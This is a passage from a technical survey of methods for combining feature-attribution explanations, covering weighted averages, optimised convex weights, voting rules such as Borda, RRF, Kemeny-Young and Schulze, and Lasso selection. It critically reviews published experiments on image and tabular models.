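| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | 31% |

The average resisted the attacks better on every measure but was far from immune. The attacks on AGG-Mean changed the images less than the attacks on single explainers did (a mean squared change of 0.0013, against 0.0027 to 0.0110). Rieger and Hansen read this as further evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the attack on the average was weaker, in which case the comparison would overstate the average's advantage. They did not attack AGG-Var because it is hard to optimise against. The results and the attack method both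 date from 2019, so they provide little evidence about attacks designed since then to defeat averages.

### Weights from quality scores

If some explainers are better than others, an obvious step is to measure their quality and weight them accordingly. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, introduced the method that later work calls Autoweighted. For each explainer k, they add up several quality measures M, multiplied by priorities v that the analyst chooses, to get an ensemble score ES. The combined explanation is the average weighted by these scores:

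ESₖ = Σ over m of vₘ Mₘ(k)

φ = Σ over k of ESₖ γₖ φₖ / Σ over k of ESₖ

The factor γₖ puts the explainers on a common scale, for example by dividing each explanation by its largest absolute score.

For images, Bobek and colleagues use two quality measures with equal priority. Stability is the average similarity between the explanation of an input and the explanations of nearby inputs. Consistency is the average similarity between the explanations that one explainer gives for several models trained on the same task. They calculate the similarity of two explanations as one minus the average absolute difference between their scores for each image segment.

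This similarity hardly distinguishes the explainers, because most segments of an image score close to zero. If two explanations differ by 0.5 on five segments out of 100, their similarity is still 1 − 2.5/100 = 0.975. Three explainers with ensemble scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 would get almost equal weights of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32. Bobek and colleagues found that the scores varied little across their face images. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues say that Autoweighted can behave like a plain mean because the ensemble scores are similar.

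A more sensitive similarity measure would fix that problem but not two others. Stability and consistency both reward explainers for not changing, so an explainer that returned the same map for every input and every model would get a perfect score on both. Consistency can even penalise a faithful explainer, which would give different explanations for two equally accurate models if they used different features. Consistency also requires several trained models, which users of a single published model may not have.

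The other problem is that combining good explanations doesn't guarantee a good result. When Bobek and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP on a synthetic dataset and gave most of the priority to stability, some explanations became more stable than SHAP's, but overall stability stayed the same or got worse. They acknowledge that averaging highly stable explanations need not give a stable result. Their weights depend only on how each explainer performs alone, so they can't account for whether the explainers' errors cancel or add up.

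### Weights learned from human-drawn masks

SupervisedXAI uses human-drawn outlines to learn how to combine explanations. Zou, Goh and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia and COVID-19* for a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with respiratory infections. They used SHAP and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) as the explainers.

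As Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues describe the procedure, the analyst flattens all of an image's explanations into one row of numbers and its human-drawn mask into another. The analyst then trains a kernel ridge regression, which can fit nonlinear relationships and penalises complicated ones, to predict the mask from the explanations. For a new image, the predicted mask is the combined explanation. In their own version, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues give images with small masks more weight in the regression, so that large objects don't dominate it.

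The regression is trained to predict the mask, and its objective doesn't include the model's output. For the model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, faithful explainers highlight the snow. A regression trained on outlines of dogs would learn to shift the importance from the snow to the dog. The resulting explanation would look more convincing than the originals but hide the model's reliance on snow, a fault that an explanation should reveal. It is therefore unsurprising that SupervisedXAI scored high on the pointing game and poorly on pixel flipping in the earlier comparison.

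The regression can do fairly well without using the explanations. Photographers usually put the main object in the middle, so predicting the average mask for every image would often be roughly right. That may be why the combined maps had their highest scores near the centre and almost none at the edges. The method also can't show evidence against a prediction, because masks contain only zeros and ones.

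Zou and colleagues evaluated the combination with three radiologists, who trusted it more than LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++. The average overlap between the combined explanations and the regions the radiologists considered relevant was 0.36 (shared area divided by combined area). Zou and colleagues describe the combination only as comparable to the other explainers on tests of how the model's decision changed when the highlighted region was absent. One would expect this from a method that optimises agreement with people. The combination may suit a user who wants help locating an abnormality, but a radiologist's trust in a map is poor evidence that the model used the highlighted region.

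### Weights that minimise a quality measure

Decker and colleagues calculate the weights that give the combined explanation the best possible score on a chosen measure. Their method works for any measure of the form

Q(φ) = E ‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²

where γ₁ is a random matrix that extracts some quantity from the attribution and γ₂ is the value which that quantity should have. Q is then an average squared error, so lower is better. For infidelity, γ₁φ is the sum of the scores in a randomly chosen part of the input, and γ₂ is the actual drop in output when that part is replaced. For average sensitivity, γ₁ leaves the attribution as it is, and γ₂ is the attribution for a slightly changed input. Maximum sensitivity and faithfulness correlation do not have this form, since one is a maximum and the other a correlation. Decker and colleagues use them only to check whether the improvements carry over.

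Because the weights add up to one, the error of the combination is the weighted sum of the explainers' errors:

γ₁φ_w − γ₂ = Σ wᵢ (γ₁φᵢ − γ₂)

For sensitivity, each explainer's error is the change in its own scores. Squaring and averaging gives

Q(φ_w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Gᵢⱼ

where Gᵢⱼ is the average product of the errors of explainers i and j. The diagonal of this error matrix contains each explainer's own Q. The entries off the diagonal are large when two explainers make the same errors and small or negative when their errors cancel.

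Finding the best convex weights is a quadratic program: it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The function is convex, so any minimum the software finds is the lowest possible. To optimise several measures at once, the analyst multiplies each one's error matrix by its priority and adds the results. Decker and colleagues estimate the error matrix from 50 random changes to the input and compute new weights for every prediction.

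Suppose two explainers have the error matrix [[4, 1], [1, 2]]. With weight a on explainer 1, the error of the combination is

4a² + 2a(1 − a) + 2(1 − a)² = 4a² − 2a + 2

The error is smallest at a = 0.25, where it is 1.75. If the off-diagonal entries are 2.5 instead of 1, the error becomes a² + a + 2. This increases as a rises from zero, so the best choice is to ignore explainer 1.

| Weights | Error with off-diagonal 1 | Error with off-diagonal 2.5 |
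|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 alone | 4 | 4 |
| Explainer 2 alone | 2 | 2 |
| Equal | 2 | 2.75 |
| Inverse to each explainer's error (1/3, 2/3) | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Optimal | 1.75 (0.25, 0.75) | 2 (0, 1) |

Weighting explainers by the inverse of their error is nearly optimal in one case and clearly worse than using explainer 2 alone in the other, although the explainers' own errors are the same in both. Any method that scores explainers one at a time, as Autoweighted does, has this weakness. With two explainers, mixing helps only if the off-diagonal entry is smaller than the better explainer's own error. For the function min(x₁, x₂) from earlier sections, the off-diagonal entry for infidelity is 0.167, which equals the infidelity of the Shapley attribution, so the best convex combination of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is the Shapley attribution alone.

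### What the two theorems guarantee

The improvement theorem of Decker and colleagues, introduced in the section on evaluation, extends the decomposition for the plain mean to unequal weights and to every measure in their class. In the example with off-diagonal 1, the optimal weights give a weighted average error of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. Disagreement between the explainers reduces this by 0.75, so the combined attribution has an error of 1.75. The theorem holds whether the weights are good or bad, so it doesn't show that the chosen weights are good.

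Their other theorem concerns weights estimated from a limited sample. With k explainers and m random changes to the input, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

Q(estimated weights) − Q(best weights) ≤ C √(4 ln(16k/δ) / m)

The bound on the gap therefore shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. However, according to the proof, the constant C is at least five times the largest squared error that an explainer can make on one random change. With seven explainers, 50 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest squared error, but the gap can never exceed the largest squared error. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the sample size used in the experiments, and it would need more than 770 samples before it could. For sensitivity, C also grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

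The evidence that 50 samples are enough comes instead from the experiments, in which Decker and colleagues scored the weights on 200 new changes to each image.

### Results of optimised weights

The main experiments used 500 ImageNet photographs and seven explainers at a time, with all scores made positive and scaled to a maximum of one. The infidelity results were:

| Model | Best single explainer | Plain mean | Weights optimised for infidelity |
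|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean did worse than a single explainer on all five models, though only slightly worse on two of them. It also did worse on all four of the smaller image collections that Decker and colleagues tested, three of them medical. The optimised weights outperformed the best single explainer in all nine cases, by 7% to 13% on the ImageNet models. AGG-Var did no better than the plain mean in most of these comparisons.

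The results for average sensitivity were similar:

| Model | Best single explainer | Plain mean | Weights optimised for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

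VarGrad scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. The plain mean beat every individual explainer only on MobileNetV2.

Optimising the weights for either infidelity or robustness alone often harmed the other. Weights chosen to minimise infidelity were less robust than the plain mean on four of the five models. Weights chosen for robustness had slightly higher infidelity than the plain mean on the three convolutional networks but lower infidelity on the two transformers, DeiT and SwinT. Decker and colleagues recommend minimising the sum of infidelity and average sensitivity, the robustness measure. The resulting weights beat the plain mean on both measures for every ImageNet model.

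They report that on ResNet18, weights optimised for infidelity, one measure of faithfulness, did slightly worse than the plain mean on another, ROAD, which is a reason to be wary of optimising a single measure. ROAD deletes pixels and fills the holes with blended neighbouring pixels. The average change in confidence, where lower is better, was −9.50 with the infidelity weights and −9.57 with the plain mean. VarGrad alone reached −9.84, and the weights optimised for robustness were best at −10.37. The infidelity weights did better than the plain mean until 40% of the pixels had been removed, and worse after that.

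Shanklin and colleagues can help explain such conflicts by pointing out that people can read an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking of features, or as a selection of the most important ones. Infidelity tests the predicted changes, whereas ROAD tests the ranking, so weights that improve one score may not improve the other. Smoothness may also have contributed, since blurring alone can improve a ROAD score. An analyst should therefore fit the weights using a metric that tests what users will take the explanation to mean.

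It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from mixing explainers. The optimised weights differ from image to image, while each single-explainer result in the tables uses the same explainer for every image. Some of the gain may come from choosing a suitable explainer for each image. A fairer baseline, which the tables don't include, would pick the best single explainer for each image using the same 50 samples.

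The weights varied widely, often over the whole range from 0 to 1 for the same explainer. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well. Some of the variation may instead come from explainers that are nearly identical. Moving weight between two such explainers hardly changes the error, so small random differences in the sample can change the weights a lot. The weights are therefore unreliable for ranking explainers, even when the combination is good.

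In another experiment, Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured sparse explanations. When the object filled less than 20% of the photograph, the sparser versions got significantly more weight than when it filled over 60%. Optimising the weights can thus save the analyst from having to guess how strongly to favour sparsity.

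The time needed to fit the weights depends on the measure. With seven explainers, fitting them for infidelity took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image, because the explanations stay fixed and only the model has to run again. Fitting them for robustness took 8 to 37 seconds, because every explainer has to run on every changed copy of the image.

### Whether robust weights favour explainers that ignore the model

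Guided backpropagation is very robust but fails the randomisation test, so optimising robustness may give it weight for the wrong reason.

This objection is correct in principle. A program that minimises only sensitivity would give all the weight to an explainer that always returned the same map. Adding infidelity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a faithful explainer and a constant map have the error matrix [[1, 1], [1, 3]] for infidelity and [[1, 0], [0, 0]] for sensitivity. Minimising infidelity alone would give the faithful explainer all the weight. Minimising the sum of the two, [[2, 1], [1, 3]], gives the constant map a weight of one third.

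The experiments show signs of this too. Decker and colleagues added explainers one at a time on ResNet18, starting with DeepLIFT and VarGrad. When they added guided backpropagation as the third, the optimised sensitivity fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The next four explainers together lowered it only to 0.41. Infidelity fell similarly, from 2.69 to 2.46 with guided backpropagation and then to 2.43 with the other four. Guided backpropagation accounted for most of the improvement in this run, but this doesn't prove it was essential, because the order of addition affects how much each explainer seems to contribute.

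Weights optimised for robustness also did well on faithfulness tests and had the best ROAD score, but these results are weaker evidence for the weights than they seem, because guided backpropagation does well on those tests by itself. Its ROAD score of −9.77 was far better than the −6.23 of Integrated Gradients, which passes the randomisation test. Deletion tests may give good scores to any map that follows the outlines of objects. In the 2019 experiments, Rieger and Hansen included a simple edge detector that uses no information about the network, and LIME did not beat it. A good deletion score is therefore not enough reason to trust an explainer that fails the randomisation test.

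Decker and colleagues show how to turn the randomisation test into a measure to optimise. They use the squared distance between the explanations of the trained and the randomised model, with a minus sign so that a larger distance counts as better. The minus sign turns the bowl-shaped error function upside down, so the optimisation problem may no longer be convex and the guarantee of finding the best weights no longer applies. The measure would also reward an explainer that returned large random numbers. In their experiments, they optimise only infidelity and average sensitivity. A simpler safeguard is to remove explainers that fail the randomisation test before fitting any weights.

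### Weighting work from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work still uses equal or hand-picked weights. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* trains a text classifier with combined word scores from LIME, Integrated Gradients and a new method that asks a large language model which words distinguish one class from another. With five training examples per class, the combination raised accuracy on one dataset from 77.1% for the best single source to 79.1%. It made almost no difference on another, and on banking queries it reached 78.6%, below the 79.1% for Integrated Gradients alone. On sentences altered to mislead the classifier, the combination was the most accurate on all three datasets.

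*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) combines explanations of a model that works on a network of interacting proteins. The study converts each explainer's scores to percentile ranks and gives weights of 0.4 to Integrated Gradients, 0.4 to plain gradients and 0.2 to layer-wise relevance propagation. Relevance propagation gets a lower weight because it was only moderately good at finding proteins linked to disease. A further version searches a grid of non-negative weights for the best result. Like SupervisedXAI, the study chooses weights using outside knowledge rather than the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for finding disease proteins, but the weights are weak evidence of which explainer describes the model best, and their performance needs checking on proteins not used in the search.

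*MESD* uses convex weights in a fairness measure that compares how stable explanations are across groups, such as Black women and white men. The user can set the weights or optimise them for each explainer's reliability. If reliability means stability, the danger described above applies here too. A constant map is perfectly stable for every group, so giving it more weight would reduce the measured unfairness without changing the model.

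Averaging and weighting also apply within a single explainer. Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline, and a common remedy, Expected Gradients, averages the results over many baselines with equal weights. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead weights each baseline by how faithful an explanation it produces. The study reports better fidelity and stability than earlier methods that use several baselines, but a longer running time.

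A related question is whether to average explanations of several models or to average the models and explain the result. For Integrated Gradients the two are identical, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the same is true of the integral along the path, so

IG(x, (f₁ + … + f_B)/B) = (IG(x, f₁) + … + IG(x, f_B))/B

This requires the same baseline for all the models and no rescaling of the individual explanations. Vascotto and colleagues average explanations of a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, but first rescale each explanation to a length of one. Rescaling can change the result substantially. If one model's attribution is (4, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the averaged model's attribution is (2, 0.5), so feature 1 matters four times as much as feature 2. Rescaling first gives (1,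 0) and (0, 1), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Each model then has equal influence on the feature scores, but the mean no longer explains the averaged model's prediction.

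## Combining rankings with voting rules

An analyst who can't put the scores on a common scale can treat each explainer as a voter and combine the rankings with rules designed for elections.

Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. Suppose explainer 3 in the eight-feature example gave the irrelevant feature G a score of 1.8 instead of 0.18. Even if each explainer's scores were normalised to sum to one, G would have the highest mean score, at 0.25 compared with 0.22 for A. In the rankings, G would only move from third to first in one of the three lists, and A, B, C and E would still have the four best average ranks.

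Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them, which matters most when many features score close to zero and their order is mostly noise. If two explainers rank a feature 1st out of 100 and a third ranks it 70th, its average rank is 24, worse than that of a feature that all three rank 20th.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from search engines, where people have judged which documents are relevant. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, combined keyword search with neural search on nine datasets. On all nine, a weighted average of normalised scores did better than reciprocal rank fusion, a popular rank-based rule, by 0.015 to 0.032 on a quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. On four, reciprocal rank fusion did worse than the better of the two searches alone.

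However, Bruch and colleagues used relevance judgements to tune the weight, and nobody has such judgements for explanations of a real model. They also found that the choice of normalisation hardly matters, because changing it mostly shifts the best weight. An analyst who fixes equal weights in advance can't adjust the weight to compensate. This supports Pratama and Tseng, who call the ranking from averaging normalised SHAP and LIME scores "an artefact of the normalisation".

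### Borda count and reciprocal rank fusion

With n features, the Borda count gives n − 1 points to the first feature in each ranking, n − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Sorting the features by total points gives the same order as sorting them by average rank.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives more weight to the top places. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, score each item d by

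RRF(d) = Σ over rankings r of 1 / (k + r(d))

where r(d) is the item's rank and k is a constant, usually 60. A larger k reduces the influence of a single ranking that puts an item near the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by explainer 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by explainer 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by explainer 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
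| Sum of ranks | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Borda points | 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| RRF score, k = 60 | 0.0489 | 0.0479 | 0.0471 | 0.0464 | 0.0466 | 0.0457 | 0.0457 | 0.0441 |

Like the majority vote and the plain mean, both rules select A, B and C, plus the irrelevant feature E instead of the relevant feature D.

With k = 60 and only eight features, RRF is almost the same as Borda, because the scores from 1/61 to 1/68 fall almost on a straight line. A smaller k can change the order. If three explainers rank one feature 1st, 8th and 8th and another 5th each time, RRF ranks the second feature higher at k = 60 and the first higher at k = 0. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study on document search and found that the exact value wasn't critical, but Bruch and colleagues found that results varied widely when each search system had its own k. Neither study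 tested feature rankings, so they give no particular reason to use 60 for them.

Borda is useful when the scores aren't available. In *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, each site sends the server only a list of feature names in order of importance, and the server combines the lists by Borda count. *Explainable AI reveals tissue pathology and psychosocial drivers of opioid prescription* adapts Borda to SHAP rankings from several models that don't all contain the same features. It gives missing features zero and rescales each model's ranks to sum to one. If the top feature gets the most points, it receives half of the total in a model with three features but only 18% in a model with ten, so shorter lists have more influence on which feature comes first.

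The Borda order of two features can depend on a third. If the analyst removes C from the example, D's rank sum falls to 11 and E's only to 12, so D overtakes E even though each explainer still ranks the two in the same order as before. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, any voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and isn't controlled by one voter must sometimes let other options affect the order of two. Merging or dropping features can therefore change the order of the rest.

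### Kemeny-Young and the Schulze method

The Kemeny-Young rule chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the explainers. For every possible ranking, it counts the pairs of features that each explainer puts in the opposite order and adds up the counts across explainers.

In the example, the best ranking is A, B, E, C, D, F, G, H, with 11 disagreements. It places E above C because two of the three explainers do, whereas Borda places C higher because explainer 2 ranks C four places above E. The best ranking is identical to explainer 1's, so combining the rankings adds nothing to that explainer here.

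Eight features can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and 20 features in more than two quintillion. No known algorithm finds the best ranking quickly in every case, but software can often solve problems with a few dozen items. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms and found that the best choice depends on how strongly the rankings being combined agree.

The Schulze method also starts from pairwise majorities, but needs far less computation. Its main purpose is to resolve cycles. Suppose that of seven explainers, three rank X, Y, Z, two rank Y, Z, X, and two rank Z, X, Y. Then five rank X above Y, five rank Y above Z, and four rank Z above X, so the majorities form a cycle.

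The method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair and labels it with the number of explainers in the majority. A path is as strong as its weakest arrow. The path from X through Y to Z has strength 5 and the arrow from Z to X has strength 4, so X ranks above Z. The majority decides the order of the other two pairs, and the final order is X, Y, Z. Kemeny-Young gives the same order.

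When there are no cycles or ties, the Schulze method follows the majorities. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) explains that this is because a path made only of victories is always stronger than one that contains a defeat or a tie. The method therefore returns the Kemeny ranking in the eight-feature example.

### Rankings as noisy copies of the truth

The usual argument that a voting rule finds the right answer treats each vote as a noisy observation of the truth. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces the idea to Condorcet in 1785. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, explains it for two options. Suppose three independent voters are each right with probability 2/3, and two of them prefer x to y. The probability of these votes is 4/27 if x is better and 2/27 if y is. The majority's answer is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, the answer that makes the observed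 votes most probable.

For whole rankings, a common noise model is

P(π | π*) ∝ exp[ −γ d(π, π*) ]

Here π* is the true ranking, π is an explainer's ranking, d is the distance between them, and a larger γ means less noise. The probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the true one.

The best voting rule depends on the distance d. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the Kemeny ranking if d counts the pairs in opposite order, and the Borda ranking if d is the sum of squared differences in rank. If d is the sum of absolute differences in rank, the estimate is generally neither. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes Peyton Young's result that, under a model close to Condorcet's, the Borda winner is the most likely to be the top item if there is enough noise.

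Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, prove that any rule that awards fixed points for each place, which includes Borda and RRF, is the maximum-likelihood estimate under some noise model with independent votes. Each rule has its own model, which may be unrealistic. They also show that a rule can't be such an estimate if two groups of votes can give the same result separately but a different one when combined. The Schulze method can rank the same feature first in both groups but a different one first when they are combined, so its choice of the most important feature isn't a maximum-likelihood estimate under any model with independent votes.

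### An experiment on images

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented in April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested whether voting rules work better when the explainers fit the noise model. They used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with ImageNet photographs and three collections of medical images: BloodMNIST, DermaMNIST and BreastMNIST.

They ran ten explainers, including plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and two SHAP variants. They averaged each explainer's scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels and kept the 20 most important patches. An image at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches, so 20 patches cover about 8% of it.

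The unfiltered versions combine all ten explainers. For the filtered versions, Xu and colleagues combine only the top n explainers and measure the distance from each explainer's ranking to the combined ranking on every image. They use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares an observed distribution with a theoretical one, to check whether the distances fit the exponential noise model. They keep the smallest n that passes. The paper doesn't state how they chose the top explainers or how many passed the filter.

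They measured fidelity and consistency after replacing the 20 patches with the average colour of the dataset. Their text defines fidelity as the fall in classification performance and consistency as the share of predictions that change, but their table marks lower values as better for both. The numbers are therefore probably the accuracy that remains and the share of predictions that stay the same. The results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet were:

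| | Fidelity, unfiltered | Fidelity, filtered | Consistency, unfiltered | Consistency, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | | 0.34 | |
| Simple average | 0.37 | | 0.45 | |
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| RRF | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny-Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Without filtering, every combination had worse fidelity than the best single explainer, but with filtering, all four voting rules had better fidelity. The best single explainer still had better consistency than every combination, and filtering made Kemeny-Young slightly less consistent. This contradicts the paper's statement that combining explainers that fit the noise model consistently improves on the best one.

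The results on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, were more favourable. The filtered rules scored 0.48 to 0.49 on fidelity and 0.54 to 0.57 on consistency, while the best single explainer scored 0.52 and 0.59. Robustness to noise varied by dataset. When the experimenters added salt-and-pepper noise to the skin images, fidelity worsened by 0.033 for the best single explainer and by 0.066 to 0.099 for the filtered rules. On ImageNet, fidelity worsened slightly less for the filtered rules than for the best single explainer under the same noise.

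Xu and colleagues also tested whether explanations need to be independent. They trained each model on a separate part of the data and found no meaningful difference from training them all on the same data. Splitting the data removes only one source of dependence. Occlusion and feature ablation, for example, use nearly the same procedure whichever model they explain.

### Whether the filter is circular

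The true ranking is unknown, so the filter uses the combined ranking in its place. The test can therefore show that the explainers' rankings scatter around their consensus in a certain pattern, but not that the consensus is close to the truth. If all ten explainers ranked sharp edges highly regardless of what the model used, and differed only slightly and at random, their rankings could fit the noise model very well. The distances are also biased towards small values, because the combined ranking is computed from the same rankings it is compared with.

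The test itself may be flawed. The noise model makes each distant ranking less likely, but there are many more distant rankings than close ones. With eight features, one ranking is at distance 0 from the truth, seven order one pair differently, and 76 order three pairs differently. With γ = 1, the most common distance is therefore 3, whereas an exponential distribution peaks at 0. The paper doesn't explain whether the test allows for this.

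A more basic objection is that the explainers may not share a true ranking. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods such as plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave different results for min(x₁, x₂), even though neither result contained noise. Combining explanations of several models raises a similar problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be complete, faithful to each model and the same for all of them, because equally good models can rank the features differently.

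The filter may still be useful in practice. The masking test runs the model and doesn't depend on the noise model, so the better fidelity is evidence that the filtered combinations found more influential patches. It's unclear why they did, because filtering also removes explainers, and dropping weak ones can improve a combination without any voting theory, as it did when Rieger and Hansen averaged only their two best. The experiment needed a simple average of the same filtered explainers as a control. If that average also reached about 0.31, the voting rules would not have improved on averaging.

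### Weighting rankings by several criteria

The rules above give every explainer an equal vote. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo instead weight LIME, SHAP and Anchor by their quality on each prediction. They measure quality in three ways:

- Complexity is calculated from the ranks alone, and lower is better.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between 1/rank and the change in the prediction when a baseline value replaces the feature.
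- Stability is the rank correlation between explanations from an explainer fitted to the original data and one fitted to a noisy copy.

To turn these measures into one weight per explainer, they use TOPSIS, a method for choosing between options with several criteria. It divides each measure by the root of its summed squares, so that the measures have comparable sizes, and multiplies it by a priority. It then constructs an ideal option from the best value on each measure and an anti-ideal option from the worst. An explainer's weight is its closeness:

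C = distance to the worst / (distance to the best + distance to the worst)

This invented example uses two equally important measures, and higher is better for both. Their shared priority cancels out when calculating the closeness, so the distances omit it.

| | Faithfulness | Stability | Distance to best | Distance to worst | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
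| Explainer 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Explainer 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

Explainer 3 gets no weight because it is worst on both measures. It would still get none if it scored 0.59 on both, only just behind the others, because TOPSIS compares explainers only with each other.

The last step is a weighted sum in which each feature gets 1/rank² from each explainer, multiplied by that explainer's weight. First place is worth four times as much as second and nine times as much as third, so the explainers' top choices largely determine the result. With the weights in the table, E still beats D in the eight-feature example, by 0.101 to 0.100.

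The study explained predictions of random forests on three credit-scoring datasets and on data about breast cancer and student depression. It ranked the combination and the three explainers from 1 (best) to 4 on each measure and averaged the ranks over ten predictions per dataset (for student depression, the text gives ten and the table caption five). The results with TOPSIS were:

| | Complexity: combined | Complexity: best single | Stability: combined | Stability: best single | Faithfulness: combined | Faithfulness: best single |
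|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.6 | 1.7 (Anchor) | 2.4 | 1.0 (SHAP) | 2.1 | 2.0 (SHAP) |
| Taiwan credit | 1.8 | 1.5 (Anchor) | 2.9 | 1.0 (SHAP) | 2.2 | 2.2 (Anchor) |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 1.4 | 1.8 (Anchor) | 2.0 | 1.0 (SHAP) | 3.0 | 1.9 (LIME) |
| Breast cancer | 1.1 | 2.3 (Anchor) | 3.0 | 1.0 (SHAP) | 1.8 | 1.9 (SHAP) |
| Student depression | 2.0 | 1.0 (Anchor) | 3.0 | 1.1 (SHAP) | 2.6 | 2.0 (Anchor) |

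SHAP was much more stable than the combination on every dataset. On faithfulness, the combination was significantly better than another method only once, on the breast cancer data. On PAKDD2010 it tied with Anchor for the worst faithfulness, although the study's summary describes it as best or second-best on complexity and faithfulness. With EDAS, an alternative to TOPSIS that compares each explainer with the average instead of the best and worst, it was the worst outright on that dataset. It therefore did not meet the study's goal of never coming last.

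The combination did best on complexity, but this measure has a flaw. Its formula is

(Σ 1/Rᵢ) × log(d + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × standard deviation of R)

where Rᵢ is the rank of feature i and d is the number of features. If no features tie, the ranks are always the numbers from 1 to d, so every ranking gets the same score. With eight features and natural logarithms, that score is about 12.8. Differences in complexity therefore depend only on how each method produces and handles ties, which has little to do with how simple an explanation is for a reader.

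This also weakens the study's conclusion that the weighted sum is better than a Condorcet rule, which ranks features by pairwise majorities. In a comparison on five predictions per dataset, the Condorcet rule came last on complexity nearly every time. The two rules had similar average ranks on stability. The weighted sum had the better average rank on faithfulness for three datasets, and the Condorcet rule did for two.

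The study uses the same three measures to set the weights and to judge the result, so the comparison favours its own method. It doesn't include an unweighted combination of the same rankings, so the results don't show whether the weights help. The method also takes a lot of computation, because measuring stability means running SHAP several times for each prediction.

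## Selecting features with the Lasso

Votes, averages and rankings all combine the explainers' outputs. An analyst can instead use the explainers only to propose candidate features, then fit a regression to the model's behaviour to decide which to keep. The Lasso is the usual choice because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

### How the penalty produces zeros

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method as a linear regression with a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. An equivalent version replaces the limit with a penalty and chooses the coefficients β that minimise

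Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the response for sample i, xᵢⱼ is that sample's value of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The features have to be on a common scale before fitting. Otherwise income in pounds would need a coefficient a thousand times smaller than income in thousands of pounds, and would be penalised much less.

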